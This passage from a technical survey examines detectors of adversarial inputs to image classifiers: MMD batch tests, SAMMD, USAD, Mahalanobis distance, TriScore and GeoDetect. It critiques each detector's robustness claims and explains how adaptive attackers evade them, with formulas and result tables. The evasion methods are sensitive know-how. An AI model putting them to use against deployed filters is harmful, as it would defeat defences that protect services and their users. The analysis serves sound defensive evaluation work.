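Researchers have kept using all three scores, mostly on new kinds of data or in new feature spaces. Chen and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Artifact Detection in EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces*, applied dropout uncertainty and LID to classifiers of brain signals and reported that both could detect white-box attacks. The attacker in these tests knows the classifier but ignores the detector, so the attacks are oblivious in the sense used here. *Geometry-Guided Adversarial Prompt Detection via Curvature and Local Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) found that the LID of individual words could not separate adversarial prompts from benign ones, but that a version computed for whole prompts averaged 19.5 on adversarial prompts and 3.5 on benign ones. These averages do not show how well the score would detect prompts designed to lower it.

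Razmjoo, Sharifian and Bagheri Shouraki (2025), in *GradID*, measure the intrinsic dimension of the loss gradient with respect to the network's parameters. They expect it to be lower for adversarial inputs, the reverse of what Ma and colleagues found for activations. They report detection rates above 92% on CIFAR-10 against standard attacks on the classifier, including AutoAttack. But their formula computes the loss from the true label, which a deployed filter would not have. Any misclassified input has a large loss under the true label, so some of the signal may come from the misclassification itself.

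Two later papers do claim robustness to informed attackers. *Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017) keeps the kernel density score but trains the classifier with a different loss, reverse cross-entropy, and reports that white-box attackers then need more precise calculations and larger changes to the input. In *GeoDetect*, Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026) apply LID, kernel density and two other distance scores to models that process images and text together, and say the scores also detect adaptive attacks.

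The case for GeoDetect rests partly on a theoretical result that adversarial inputs lie further, on average, from randomly chosen clean ones. Individual adversarial inputs can still be exceptions, and an adaptive attacker searches for them. In both projects, the evidence that the detector resists informed attackers comes from its own designers. Ma and colleagues had similar evidence for LID, from an adaptive attack that failed almost every time, but an oblivious attack with a higher confidence setting was enough to overturn it.

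## Testing batches of inputs with maximum mean discrepancy

The filters described so far check one input at a time. But the argument that adversarial examples must follow a different distribution from the training data is about a population of inputs, so Grosse and colleagues also tested inputs in batches. They used a statistical two-sample test to decide whether a new batch came from the same distribution as a set of inputs that the defender knew to be natural. In their main experiments, the new batch was either all natural or all adversarial.

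The test starts from the null hypothesis that both sets come from the same distribution, and rejects it if they differ more than chance would explain. Its type I error is the share of clean batches it rejects (the false positive rate for batches), and its power is the share of adversarial batches it rejects (the true positive rate). The defender chooses the acceptable type I error, called the significance level α, in advance, and usually sets it to 5%.

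### Maximum mean discrepancy

Take any function f that turns an image into a number, and average it over each set. If the two distributions are the same, the true averages agree for every f. If they differ, some f gives different averages. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the largest gap that any function in a chosen class can produce:

MMD(P, Q) = sup | E f(X) − E f(Y) |, over every f in the class,

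where X is a natural input from distribution P and Y is an input from the distribution Q behind the new batch.

Searching all continuous functions is impossible, so statisticians use a class built from a kernel k(x, y), which measures how similar two inputs are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − y‖² / σ²), which also appears in the kernel density score. The search then has an exact answer:

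MMD² = E[ k(X, X′) + k(Y, Y′) − 2k(X, Y) ],

where X′ and Y′ are second, independent draws. This is the average similarity within each set, minus twice the average similarity between the sets. With a Gaussian kernel, it is zero only if the distributions are identical.

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, give the standard estimator for two sets of n inputs:

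(1 / (n(n − 1))) · Σ Hᵢⱼ, summed over all i ≠ j, with

Hᵢⱼ = k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − k(xᵢ, yⱼ) − k(yᵢ, xⱼ).

Skipping the i = j terms avoids comparing any input with itself. This makes the estimator unbiased, so its average over many samples approaches the true MMD². A single estimate can be negative, even though the true MMD² can't be.

Suppose each input is one number and σ = 1. The natural inputs are 0 and 1, and the new ones are 3 and 4. The similarity within each set is e⁻¹, or 0.37. Between the sets, k(0, 4) is almost zero and k(1, 3) is 0.02. H₁₂, H₂₁ and the estimate are therefore all about 0.72.

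A permutation test shows whether 0.72 is large. The defender computes the estimate a for the real sets, then pools all the inputs, shuffles them into two new sets, and computes the estimate b for those. After many shuffles, the defender rejects the null hypothesis if a is above the 95th percentile of the b values. If the two sets really do share a distribution, it makes no difference which input went into which set, so a should look like a typical b. (Carlini and Wagner describe the same procedure with the comparison reversed, rejecting when a is smaller than b, so implementers should follow Gao and colleagues.)

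With two points in each set, the test cannot reach 5% significance. Four points can be split into two pairs in only three ways, so a third of all shuffles restore the original pairs, {0, 1} and {3, 4}. In this example, all of those shuffles give an estimate at least as high as the real one, so the p-value (the share of shuffles that match or exceed the real estimate) is 33%. The order of the points within each set also matters slightly, because the estimator skips the comparison of each xᵢ with its own yᵢ. Even in the most favourable order, a sixth of the shuffles reproduce the real value, so the p-value cannot fall below 17% however far apart the sets are. Ignoring order, the minimum p-value is 10% with three points in each set and 2.9% with four.

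### Detection with batches of 10 to 100

Grosse and colleagues ran the test with a Gaussian kernel on three datasets. Besides MNIST, they used DREBIN, a collection of 129,013 Android apps of which 5,560 are malicious, and MicroRNA, which holds five measurements from each of 3,966 blood serum samples, some from breast cancer patients. They used the fast gradient sign method and JSMA, along with one attack designed for linear SVMs and another for decision trees. (A decision tree classifies an input through a series of yes-or-no conditions.)

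They counted an attack as confidently detected at a given batch size only if the test rejected all 200 randomly drawn batches. It accepted about 95% of clean batches, as it should at α = 5%. The smallest batches that met this standard were:

| Dataset | Fast gradient sign | JSMA | SVM attack | Decision-tree attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 50 | 100 | 10 | not detected with 500 |
| DREBIN | 50 | 50 | 10 | 50 |
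| MicroRNA | 50 | 10 | no usable attack | 50 |

Some of these attacks were easy to detect. DREBIN's features are all 0 or 1, but the fast gradient sign and SVM attacks produce values in between, so a check for non-binary values would catch them without a statistical test. On MNIST, the fast gradient sign attack could change each pixel by up to 0.275, which allows an L2 distortion of up to 7.7.

The exception on MNIST was the decision-tree attack, which changed one pixel on average. The measured MMD between its images and the training data was 0.100, slightly less than the 0.105 between untouched test images and the training data. Mirroring the digits gave an MMD of 0.306, more than a fast gradient sign attack with a budget of 0.07. The test responds to any changes in the distribution, whether or not they fool the classifier, and a successful attack may hardly change the distribution.

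Testing each class separately halved the batch size needed to detect JSMA on MNIST, from 100 to 50. In the paper's results table, this gain comes from grouping images by their original class, which would not be available to a deployed filter. According to the accompanying text, though, grouping by predicted class works better.

### A rejected batch does not identify the attack

The test does not identify which inputs in a rejected batch are adversarial. Grosse and colleagues call this its main limitation and compare the test to an intrusion alarm that reveals malicious activity but not the specific intrusion. They also tried the kernel test and other simple outlier tests on single inputs. Many of these methods could not handle high-dimensional data with good confidence, so they turned to the extra output class.

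This limitation is serious when attacks are rare. In the earlier example, a service receives a million inputs a day, of which 1 in 10,000 is adversarial. Batches of 100 would give 10,000 tests a day. About 100 of the batches would contain an attack, nearly always one adversarial input among 99 clean ones. Such a batch is much harder to detect than the all-adversarial batches in the table. At α = 5%, the test would also reject about 495 clean batches a day. If the service refused everything in them, it would turn away about 49,500 legitimate inputs.

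The test is better suited to vetting a whole dataset. Gao and colleagues describe a company that gets training data from hired outside annotators, some of whom may be working for a competitor and adding adversarial images. The company can test each annotator's contribution and drop the suspicious ones without identifying individual adversarial images.

### The same test against a stronger attack

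Carlini and Wagner first confirmed that the test accepts batches of natural images. They then gave it targeted adversarial examples from their own attack, which they had not designed to evade the test. On MNIST, the test failed to reject a batch of 100, the largest size that Grosse and colleagues had needed for any attack they detected. On CIFAR-10, it failed even with all 10,000 test images.

The size of the changes probably explains much of the difference on MNIST. Carlini and Wagner's attack needed a mean L2 distortion of 2.05 there, compared with the 7.7 that the fast gradient sign budget allowed. They concluded that statistical tests would need significant modification to detect adversarial examples, since even one of the most powerful tests for high-dimensional data had failed. But the test may have failed to distinguish the two distributions only because it had too little power, a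 possibility that Gao and colleagues investigated.

### A kernel that uses the classifier's features

Gao and colleagues repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 with six attacks and also found that the Gaussian-kernel test failed. They attributed the failure to how earlier researchers had used the test, arguing that a Gaussian kernel on pixels measures image similarity poorly and that the earlier work had not tuned the kernel's bandwidth σ to maximise the test's power. They also argued that the permutation test assumes the images are independent, but adversarial images often aren't, for example when an attacker makes several from one photograph.

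Their replacement, the semantic-aware MMD test or SAMMD, uses the kernel

k(x, y) = [ (1 − γ) · s(x, y) + γ ] · q(x, y).

Here q is a Gaussian kernel on pixels, s is a Gaussian kernel on the activations of one of the classifier's last layers, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose an adversarial image of a cat looks much like a natural one, so q is 0.95, but the classifier's activations for the two differ so much that s is 0.01. With γ = 0.1, k is about 0.10, while a kernel on pixels alone would give 0.95. Keeping q in the formula ensures that the MMD is zero only when the distributions are identical.

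To choose γ and the two bandwidths, SAMMD splits both the natural and the suspicious data. On one part, it searches for the values that maximise

J = MMD² / σ_H,

where σ_H measures how much the estimate varies from sample to sample when the distributions differ. A high J means that the difference stands out clearly from the noise, which gives the test high power. The test itself runs on the other part of the data. In the experiments, the tuning part held 500 natural and 500 suspicious images, so a result for a small batch also depends on the 500 suspicious images used for tuning.

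SAMMD replaces shuffling with a method called the wild bootstrap, which multiplies each Hᵢⱼ by two random weights instead of moving inputs between sets. The weights follow

Wₜ = e^(−1/l) · Wₜ₋₁ + √(1 − e^(−2/l)) · zₜ,

where zₜ is a fresh standard normal number. Neighbouring weights resemble each other more as l grows, which imitates dependence between neighbouring inputs. After centring the weights on zero, the test recomputes the statistic many times, and the p-value is the share of results at least as high as the real one.

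Dependence is the weakest part of this explanation of the earlier failure. It makes a test reject too often, so it cannot explain why Carlini and Wagner's test did not reject. Gao and colleagues also showed the excess rejections on sets of adversarial images, whereas a filter's false alarms come from clean ones. The dependence they measured was slight. Their score for adversarial images was about 2% higher than for natural images at a budget of 8/255, and 14% higher at 20/255. They chose l = 0.2 because it brought the type I error on natural data closest to 5%. That value makes the correlation between neighbouring weights e⁻⁵, or 0.7%, so the version they ran made almost no allowance for dependence. The better kernel probably accounts for most of the improvement.

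With batches of 500 CIFAR-10 images and a perturbation budget of 8/255, SAMMD had more power against all six attacks than any of the six existing tests Gao and colleagues compared it with. It also worked when the features came from a different network than the one under attack. Its type I error was 5.3% on SVHN and 4.9% on Tiny-ImageNet, close to the intended 5%. An MMD test on local intrinsic dimensionality scores rejected clean batches far more than 5% of the time, so Gao and colleagues excluded it from the comparison.

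Gao and colleagues show SAMMD's power only as curves. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports that an MMD test on the same kind of features detected 91.4% of adversarial batches of 100, 78.2% of batches of 50 and 59.3% of batches of 20. These results weaken Carlini and Wagner's broad conclusion, because they show that adversarial examples from standard attacks differ measurably from natural images as a group if the test uses the network's features.

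### An attacker who knows about the kernel

Gao and colleagues also tested SAMMD against two attacks designed to evade it. An attack on the classifier alone fooled it every time. The first evasive attack used projected gradient descent to lower J, the quantity that SAMMD maximises, and 89.08% of its images fooled the classifier. The second lowered J while also raising the classifier's loss, and 61.34% of its images fooled the classifier. SAMMD still detected batches from both evasive attacks, and Gao and colleagues concluded that evading the test makes an attack less able to mislead the classifier.

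The second attack seems to have been badly optimised, because adding a term that rewards misclassification should not reduce misclassification from 89% to 61% unless the two terms conflict or one outweighs the other. Both attacks targeted a kernel with fixed parameters. Gao and colleagues argue that an attacker can do no better, because the real test retunes its kernel on each new dataset. But retuning changes only three parameters, and an attacker could lower J for many settings of them at once, much as attacks on random filters average over the randomness.

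A more direct approach applies the feature-matching attack described earlier to the whole batch, at the layer whose features the kernel uses. Each input has to copy the features of a different natural image, and the mix of classes should be typical. If the matches are close, the batch's features are then distributed like those of natural images, whatever the kernel's parameters. If every input copied the same natural image, each would pass a detector that uses only those features, but together they would form an unnaturally tight cluster that a batch test could detect. The pixel part of the kernel would still register the small changes to the images, but a Gaussian kernel on pixels had already failed to detect attacks that weren't designed to evade it. Gao and colleagues report no attack of this kind, so SAMMD's resistance to it is unknown.

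### Attacks on the tests themselves

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, attacked the tests without a classifier. They started with two sets that differ, such as pictures of cats and pictures of dogs, and altered one slightly so that a test would accept both as coming from the same distribution. For each test, they used a criterion like J, which is high when the test has high power. Their attack uses 50 steps of projected gradient descent to lower a weighted sum of the criteria for several tests.

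They attacked six tests. Two use MMD, one with a tuned Gaussian kernel and one with a kernel learned by a neural network. Two train a classifier to tell the sets apart and measure how well it does, one using its labels and the other its confidence. The mean embedding test compares the sets' average similarities to a few chosen points, and the smooth characteristic function test compares the sets at a few chosen frequencies. The ensemble rejects if any of the six does. The table gives the tests' power with batches of 500, under an L∞ budget of 0.05 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

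| Test | MNIST, no attack | MNIST, attacked | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD, Gaussian kernel | 90.4% | 10.2% | 100% | 27.9% |
| MMD, learned kernel | 100% | 8.7% | 100% | 18.7% |
| Classifier, labels | 100% | 0.3% | 100% | 10.7% |
| Classifier, confidence | 100% | 0.5% | 100% | 11.9% |
| Mean embedding | 100% | 6.2% | 100% | 7.9% |
| Smooth characteristic function | 38.6% | 0.1% | 3.3% | 0% |
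| Ensemble of all six | 100% | 21.3% | 100% | 42.9% |

The ensemble keeps more power than its members but can reject more clean batches. If each test rejects 5% of clean batches, the ensemble may reject up to 30% of them, depending on how often the tests reject the same ones.

Xu and colleagues also tried a limited-knowledge attack on MNIST, using substitute tests. This reduced the ensemble's power only to 75%. The learned-kernel test kept 56% of its power, but the Gaussian-kernel test kept only 15%.

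Their hardened test, MMD-RoD, applies adversarial training to the learned kernel. At each training step, an attack alters one set to lower the criterion, and the defender then adjusts the kernel to raise it. When a new attack targeted MMD-RoD and the other six tests together, MMD-RoD's power was 98% on MNIST and 91% on CIFAR-10, compared with 100% on both without an attack. On two artificial datasets and one of particle physics measurements, its power under attack was only 19%, 0% and 23%. Even without an attack, its power was only 61% and 53% on two of these three datasets.

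The strong image results come from the test's own designers, and their attack has a known weakness because the weights in its sum must be set by hand. Xu and colleagues saw the ensemble's power rise again on data with more dimensions and attributed this to badly chosen weights. An attack with better weights could also lower the figures for the hardened test.

Attacking a filter is also a different task, because the altered inputs have to fool a classifier too, and Xu and colleagues' objective has no term for that. Their results show that small changes can hide even the difference between cats and dogs from a test, but they don't show how many of the altered images could also be misclassified within the same limit on the size of the changes. Unlike in their setting, though, an attacker on a filter may need only a few adversarial inputs and can fill the rest of the batch with ordinary images.

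### Smaller batches and uncertainty

Zhou and colleagues designed USAD (Uncertainty-aware Statistical Adversarial Detection) to work on smaller batches. They argue that MMD mainly detects shifts in the average of the kernel's features and is insensitive to how widely a batch spreads around that average. With enough data, MMD with a suitable kernel would detect any difference between distributions, but a defender may have only a few inputs.

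USAD's first statistic, variance discrepancy, compares the spread of the two sets. For a kernel ℓ on the classifier's features f(x), the spread of the natural distribution P is

V_P = E[ ℓ(f(X), f(X)) ] − E[ ℓ(f(X), f(X′)) ].

With a Gaussian kernel, every input has a similarity of 1 to itself, so the spread is 1 minus the average similarity of two different inputs. If that average is 0.6 for natural images and 0.3 for a new batch, their spreads are 0.4 and 0.7. For the second statistic, USAD adds Gaussian noise to the inputs and compares how the features vary in response. It combines the two statistics with weights that account for their correlation, and uses a permutation test to set the threshold.

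Zhou and colleagues tested perturbation budgets from 1/255 to 8/255 and batches of 10 to 80 inputs on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. With ten inputs and a budget of 4/255, they report a power of essentially 1, at least 24.8% better than earlier batch tests. They also report that the defence withstood attacks it had not seen before, attacks transferred from other models, and an adaptive attack.

The claim that USAD is robust to adaptive attacks comes from its designers, and both of its statistics rely on properties that attackers have already learned to change against other detectors. The log-odds detector also assumed that noise disturbs adversarial images more than natural ones, and it failed against logit matching averaged over the noise. A thorough test of USAD would match the features of many different natural images, again averaging over the noise, so that both the batch's spread and its response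 to noise look normal.

USAD also has the limits of batch testing. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a harmless change in the inputs can trigger an alarm if it alters the properties the test measures. They propose using the test to monitor a queue of recent queries and sending rejected batches to a human reviewer or a further defence. The batches in their experiments were at least 20% adversarial, or two inputs in a batch of ten. If an attacker sent only one adversarial input for every thousand ordinary ones, about 92% of batches of 80 would contain no adversarial inputs, and most of the rest would contain just one.

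## General out-of-distribution scores against an attacker

Most of the detectors described so far came from research on adversarial examples. Other researchers designed scores to detect inputs unlike the training data, such as a photograph of a shoe sent to a network that reads digits, with no attacker in mind. Many of these scores work on a trained classifier without retraining it, which makes them tempting to reuse as security filters.

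### Confidence, energy and Mahalanobis distance

The simplest score is the classifier's own confidence, or maximum softmax probability:

Conf(x) = maxₖ exp(Z(x)ₖ) / Σₗ exp(Z(x)ₗ).

The detector rejects inputs with low confidence. The energy score uses the same logits but skips the step that makes them add up to 1:

E(x) = −T · log Σₖ exp(Z(x)ₖ / T),

where T is a constant, the temperature. Here the detector rejects inputs with high energy. With two classes and T = 1, logits of (9, 1) and (5, −3) both give a confidence of 99.97%, because softmax depends only on the difference between them. The energies are about −9 and −5, so energy also registers that the network found less evidence for either class in the second input.

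The confidence and energy scores both depend on outputs that an attack on the classifier already manipulates. If the attack keeps raising the wrong class's logit, confidence goes up and energy goes down as a side effect. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, set the confidence threshold on a CIFAR-10 network to reject 5% of clean images. That threshold rejected 53% of photographs of house numbers, which are out-of-distribution for that network, but none of the adversarial examples generated by projected gradient descent.

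Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, took their measurement from the last hidden layer, as the kernel density score does. Let φ(x) be its activations, μ_c their average over the training images of class c, and Σ a covariance matrix that all the classes share. The score is

M(x) = max_c −(φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c),

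which is minus the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class. This is ordinary squared distance after whitening, so a small move in a direction where the data hardly vary counts as a large one.

Suppose the layer has two features. Class A has its mean at (0, 0) and class B has its mean at (4, 0). In both classes, the first feature has a variance of 1 and the second has a variance of 0.04. An input at (1, 0) has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 1 from class A. An input at (0, 1) is the same Euclidean distance from class A's mean, but its squared Mahalanobis distance is 1/0.04 = 25.

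An attacker alters an image of class A so that its features move to (3, 0.6), nearer to class B. Its squared distance from B is 1²/1 + 0.6²/0.04 = 10, so a threshold of 6 would reject it. If the features were exactly Gaussian, about 5% of clean images would have a squared distance above 6 from their own class mean. An attacker who knows the formula also reduces the second feature to 0.1, which lowers the squared distance to 1.25. The detector then accepts the image, and the classifier still labels it B.

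To justify the Gaussian assumption, Lee and colleagues noted that if every class's features follow a Gaussian with the same covariance, the probability of each class given the features has exactly the softmax form. They inferred that the features of a trained softmax classifier might be Gaussian. That does not follow, since other distributions can give the same form. But they also found that choosing the class with the nearest mean was about as accurate as the original classifier.

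Softmax leaves out the term φᵀΣ⁻¹φ, which is the same for every class and so cancels when the probabilities are normalised. In the example, the second feature has no effect on the probabilities, so softmax gives inputs at (3, 0.6) and (3, 100) the same 98.2% probability of being class B. Mahalanobis distance keeps the term, so a detector that uses it would reject the second input.

Two refinements improved the score. The first moves each input a small step in the direction that raises its score, which separates familiar inputs from novel ones more clearly. The second combines scores from several layers. With both, the detector caught 96.4% of house-number images given to a CIFAR-10 network at a 5% false positive rate, compared with 54.5% for the plain score and 32.5% for confidence. Lee and colleagues also reported that it caught 95.8% of Carlini–Wagner examples, while local intrinsic dimensionality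 caught 82.9%. The first refinement is a fast gradient sign step on the detector's score, so the defender already computes the gradient that an adaptive attacker needs.

### Familiar images and alien images

An attacker can target these detectors in two ways. In the adaptive attack covered in earlier sections, the attacker starts with an image from a known class, such as a cat, and alters it until the classifier mislabels it but the detector's score still looks normal. The attacker can also start with an image that belongs to none of the classes and alter it until the detector accepts it. In that case acceptance alone is a failure, because the classifier has no correct label to give.

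*Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) illustrates the second direction with a photograph of a chimpanzee, which is not one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. A network trained to give low confidence on unfamiliar images correctly did so for this photograph, but gave it high confidence after a change of at most 0.01 to each pixel value.

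A detector that resists one attack does not necessarily resist the other, because resistance to the first depends on how the network behaves near familiar images, and resistance to the second on how it behaves near all other inputs.

Ordinary out-of-distribution benchmarks measure how well a score separates familiar images from unaltered images in other datasets, some of which resemble the training data and some of which do not. They do not test whether the score detects a perturbed image of a familiar class, such as a cat, or whether an attacker could slightly alter an unfamiliar image so that the detector accepts it.

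The scores that do best on these benchmarks can do badly even against attacks that aren't designed to evade detection. *TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) tested existing scores on four ImageNet classifiers. Confidence had an AUROC of 80% to 87% on natural novelty, but only 58% to 61% on average over ten attacks that targeted only the classifier. The AUROC of CADRef, a feature-based score with the highest average on natural novelty, fell from 87% to 59%.

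Researchers also disagree about what a robust detector should do with an adversarially altered image from a familiar class. A security filter should reject the image unless the classifier labels it correctly. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) criticises earlier detectors for treating adversarial samples as out of distribution, since an altered image of a cat still shows a cat. A detector that meets this second standard accepts such images by design, which is safe only if the classifier also labels them correctly. The meaning of a claim of "robust out-of-distribution detection" therefore depends on which standard it uses.

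### TriScore's test against itself

Gursoy and Mansard's own detector combines three signals, on the theory that an attack may leave one of them looking normal but is less likely to leave all three:

- Energy, after subtracting each class's average logit.
- A boundary probe, which compares the top class's lead with how quickly that lead changes as the features change. A small lead that changes quickly means that the decision boundary is close.
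- Transform consistency, which compares the class probabilities for an image with those for a mirrored copy and a slightly cropped one.

TriScore standardises the signals on clean images and gives most weight to whichever looks most unusual for the current input. Against the ten attacks on the classifier, its mean AUROC was higher than that of all 15 competing scores on each of the four networks, but still only 62% to 72%. At a 5% false positive rate, it caught between 6.4% and 13.2% of the attacks, compared with the 5% that rejecting inputs at random would have caught.

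Gursoy and Mansard then attacked their detector with full knowledge of it. The attack raised the classifier's loss and lowered the TriScore at the same time, using 40 steps of projected gradient descent with an L∞ budget of 4/255 on 2,000 images per network. They scaled both gradients to length 1 before adding them, so that only the weight λ would set the balance, with a higher λ putting more weight on evading the detector. One part of the boundary probe would have needed second derivatives, so they treated it as constant when computing gradients. The table gives the joint success rate at a 5% false positive rate.

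| Network | λ = 0 (classifier only) | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.0% | 96.0% | 95.3% | 70.7% | 26.2% | 24.2% |
| RegNet | 44.7% | 97.2% | 97.1% | 87.4% | 17.6% | 14.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | 33.2% | 82.4% | 86.5% | 80.6% | 24.7% | 20.2% |
| Swin-T | 16.3% | 98.9% | 99.3% | 97.4% | 31.0% | 21.6% |

With the best weight for each network, the attack succeeded on 86.5% to 99.3% of images. With a weight of 2, it succeeded on 26.2% for ResNet-50, about a third of the success rate of an attacker unaware of TriScore. An evaluator who tried only that weight would have concluded that knowing about the detector made attacks less successful.

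The scaling probably explains the sharp drop between weights of 1 and 2. As before, a and b are the gradients for the classifier and the detector, signed to help the attacker. A step along a + λb advances the attack on the classifier at a rate of 1 + λ(a·b). With λ = 1 this can't be negative. With λ = 2 it is negative whenever a·b is below −0.5, and the attack then pushes the image back towards its correct label. (The real attack uses only the sign of each entry in the combined gradient, so the calculation is approximate.)

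The attack's success rate against ViT-B/16 was 86.5%. At the best weights the classifier mislabelled at least 99.7% of the images it had originally got right, so the remaining failures came from the detector. They should not be read as partial robustness, because Gursoy and Mansard ran the attack only once per image, without restarts, and used the best single weight for the whole network. Counting an image as broken if any weight succeeds could only raise the success rate, and a selective or orthogonal attack might raise it further.

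The results at a weight of 0, where the 40-step attack ignores the detector, are harder to reconcile with TriScore's results on the ten attacks. On Swin-T, TriScore caught only 6.8% of the images from the ten attacks, yet just 16.3% of the 40-step attack's images both fooled the classifier and passed the detector. An attack that long normally fools an undefended classifier almost every time, so TriScore must have rejected most of its images. Several of the ten attacks stop just past the decision boundary, which may make their images harder to detect. Neither figure measures "non-adaptive robustness" in general, because each depends on the attacks used.

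Gursoy and Mansard also ran five standard scores, including confidence and energy, on the images they had optimised against TriScore. At least 99% of the images evaded each score. They caution that this is transfer, since they did not optimise an attack against each score separately. A dedicated attack should do at least as well, which makes the result worse for a defender. The caution matters more for comparisons, because the figure does not measure how hard each score is to evade. It also does not measure how much of the evasion came from targeting TriScore, since ordinary attacks already produce confident predictions.

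The TriScore paper states that its method is not robust to an attacker who knows about it, and limits its claim to attackers who don't. As a possible remedy, it suggests combining the signals in random or non-differentiable ways, which would hide the gradient. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had broken many defences of that type by 2018.

### Unrecognisable images that keep their label

Borji's study attacks Mahalanobis distance using an unusual kind of adversarial example. Ordinarily the change has to be small and the label has to become wrong. Borji requires the reverse:

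D(x, x′) > ε_l and f(x′) = y,

where D is the L2 distance, ε_l is a *minimum* size for the change, and y is the original, correct label. The attack lowers the classifier's loss and, whenever the image comes too close to the original, pushes it back out to the minimum distance. At large distances the result looks like coloured noise, but the network still labels it "dog" with almost complete confidence. In a pilot with five people, participants recognised 85% of clean CIFAR-10 images and 8% of those at a distance of 16. The network got all of them right.

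The attack starts from in-distribution images and produces images that are in effect out-of-distribution, but that the network treats as in-distribution. At a 5% false positive rate, the confidence and energy scores flagged none of them, but Mahalanobis distance flagged them all, even at a distance of 1.

Borji then added the Mahalanobis distance to the attack's objective:

minimise L(x′) + λ · d(x′), with x′ at least ε_l from x,

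where L is the loss for the original label. At a distance of about 12 and with λ = 0.001, detection fell from 100% to 0%, and every image kept its label. The attack still succeeded on 99% of images with λ = 0.02, but on only 16% with λ = 0.1. A second detector, fitted to separate data, also fell from 100% to 0%. Borji concludes that an attacker needs to know only that a feature-distance detector is in use, and not its parameters.

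That conclusion is right about the detector but omits the classifier's role. Both detectors use features from the same network, which the attacker knew completely. Two estimates of the same means and covariances, each from a good sample, will be nearly identical, so an image that evades one detector should evade the other. The experiment does not cover an attacker who lacks the classifier's parameters, and the images transferred poorly to a second CIFAR-10 network, which gave about half of them their original label.

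The result also doesn't show that ordinary adversarial examples can evade Mahalanobis distance as easily. Borji's attack is designed to keep the image's label and make the image look typical of its class, which are largely compatible goals, and it can change the image by any amount. An attacker who wants a cat labelled "dog" has to move the image's features from one class to the other with only a small change to the image. The feature-matching attack described earlier is a more relevant threat in that case, because an image with the same activations as a natural image of a dog also has the same Mahalanobis distance.

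Borji tried several variations:

- Evading the detector on the last hidden layer left a similar detector on an earlier layer catching 22% of the images. Attacking both at once brought both to 0%.
- On a small vision transformer, Mahalanobis distance caught only 43% of the images before any adaptation, and 0% after it.
- Adversarial training did not help. On a network with 45% accuracy under projected gradient descent, the same small penalty again took detection from 100% to 0%.

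One detector, which estimated a separate covariance for each class, seemed to resist the adaptive attack completely. Borji traced this to a threshold chosen on the same images used to fit the detector. On new clean images its false positive rate was 77% rather than 5%, so it was rejecting most images whether or not they were adversarial. With a threshold set on held-out images, it caught none of the adversarial images. This error is easy to make with any score that fits a covariance matrix. A defender can check for it by measuring the false positive rate on images used neither to fit the detector nor to set its threshold.

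### GeoDetect's claim to resist adaptive attacks

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion about geometric scores. Their detector, GeoDetect, is for models that process images and text together. It offers density, local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), Mahalanobis distance and a k-nearest-neighbour score, which is the average distance from an input to its closest neighbours in a batch of clean images.

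The main adaptive experiment covers only the nearest-neighbour and LID scores. The attacker maximises the usual attack objective minus 0.1 times the detector's score. It computes that score from a different batch of clean images than the one the detector uses. The table gives the AUROC on Flickr30k, a collection of captioned photographs, for attacks on CLIP, ALBEF and TCL that alter only the image.

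| Model | Nearest neighbours, oblivious | Nearest neighbours, adaptive | LID, oblivious | LID, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (convolutional) | 99.99% | 67.82% | 98.45% | 83.81% |
| CLIP (transformer) | 100% | 61.16% | 99.37% | 31.56% |
| ALBEF | 99.75% | 51.38% | 94.99% | 71.78% |
| TCL | 96.10% | 51.27% | 90.88% | 77.15% |

In these results, the nearest-neighbour score is not robust to the attack, and on ALBEF and TCL it does no better than guessing. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues nonetheless conclude that GeoDetect "remains robust". LID does better than the nearest-neighbour score, except on the CLIP transformer, where it ranks most adversarial images as more normal than clean ones. On a second dataset, COCO, the nearest-neighbour score got 68% to 74% under the same attack, and LID got 84% to 93%.

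The attack was also weak. It used a single weight, 0.1, and TriScore's results show how misleading results from a single weight can be. It followed the gradient of LID, which had already misled LID's designers because an image's nearest neighbours change as the image changes. Using a different batch keeps the attacker from overfitting to one set of neighbours, but averaging the gradient over many batches at every step would do this better.

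The clearest warning sign is that adding the LID term to attacks on ALBEF's and TCL's combined image-and-text features made the attacks easier to detect. On ALBEF, LID's AUROC on Flickr30k rose from 74% to 90%. An attack designed to lower a score should not produce a higher score than an attack without that goal. Part of the difference may come from the detector's settings, since the adaptive experiments on these models used smaller batches and fewer neighbours.

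The attacker sometimes doesn't need to adapt to the nearest-neighbour score. The oblivious attack on combined features already brought it to 55% on ALBEF and 33% on TCL, probably because the score uses only the image encoder. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues also report that GeoDetect withstands selective gradient descent, the stronger method from Bryniarski and colleagues, but the main adaptive results for GeoDetect are AUROC values. An independent test would need to report the joint success rate for a range of weights.

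### Training on worst-case outliers

Other researchers have changed the classifier so that its score is harder to manipulate, mostly to stop attacks that start from alien images. The starting point is outlier exposure, which trains the network on two sets of images at once:

average of L(x, y) over familiar images + κ · average of L_out(x) over outliers.

The first term is the usual loss. The second is lowest when the network spreads its probability evenly over all the classes, and κ sets its weight. The outliers are typically a large, varied set of natural images. Bitterwolf and colleagues describe the method as among the best for detecting natural out-of-distribution inputs, but it lowers the network's confidence only at the outliers themselves, and the chimpanzee image fooled a network trained this way.

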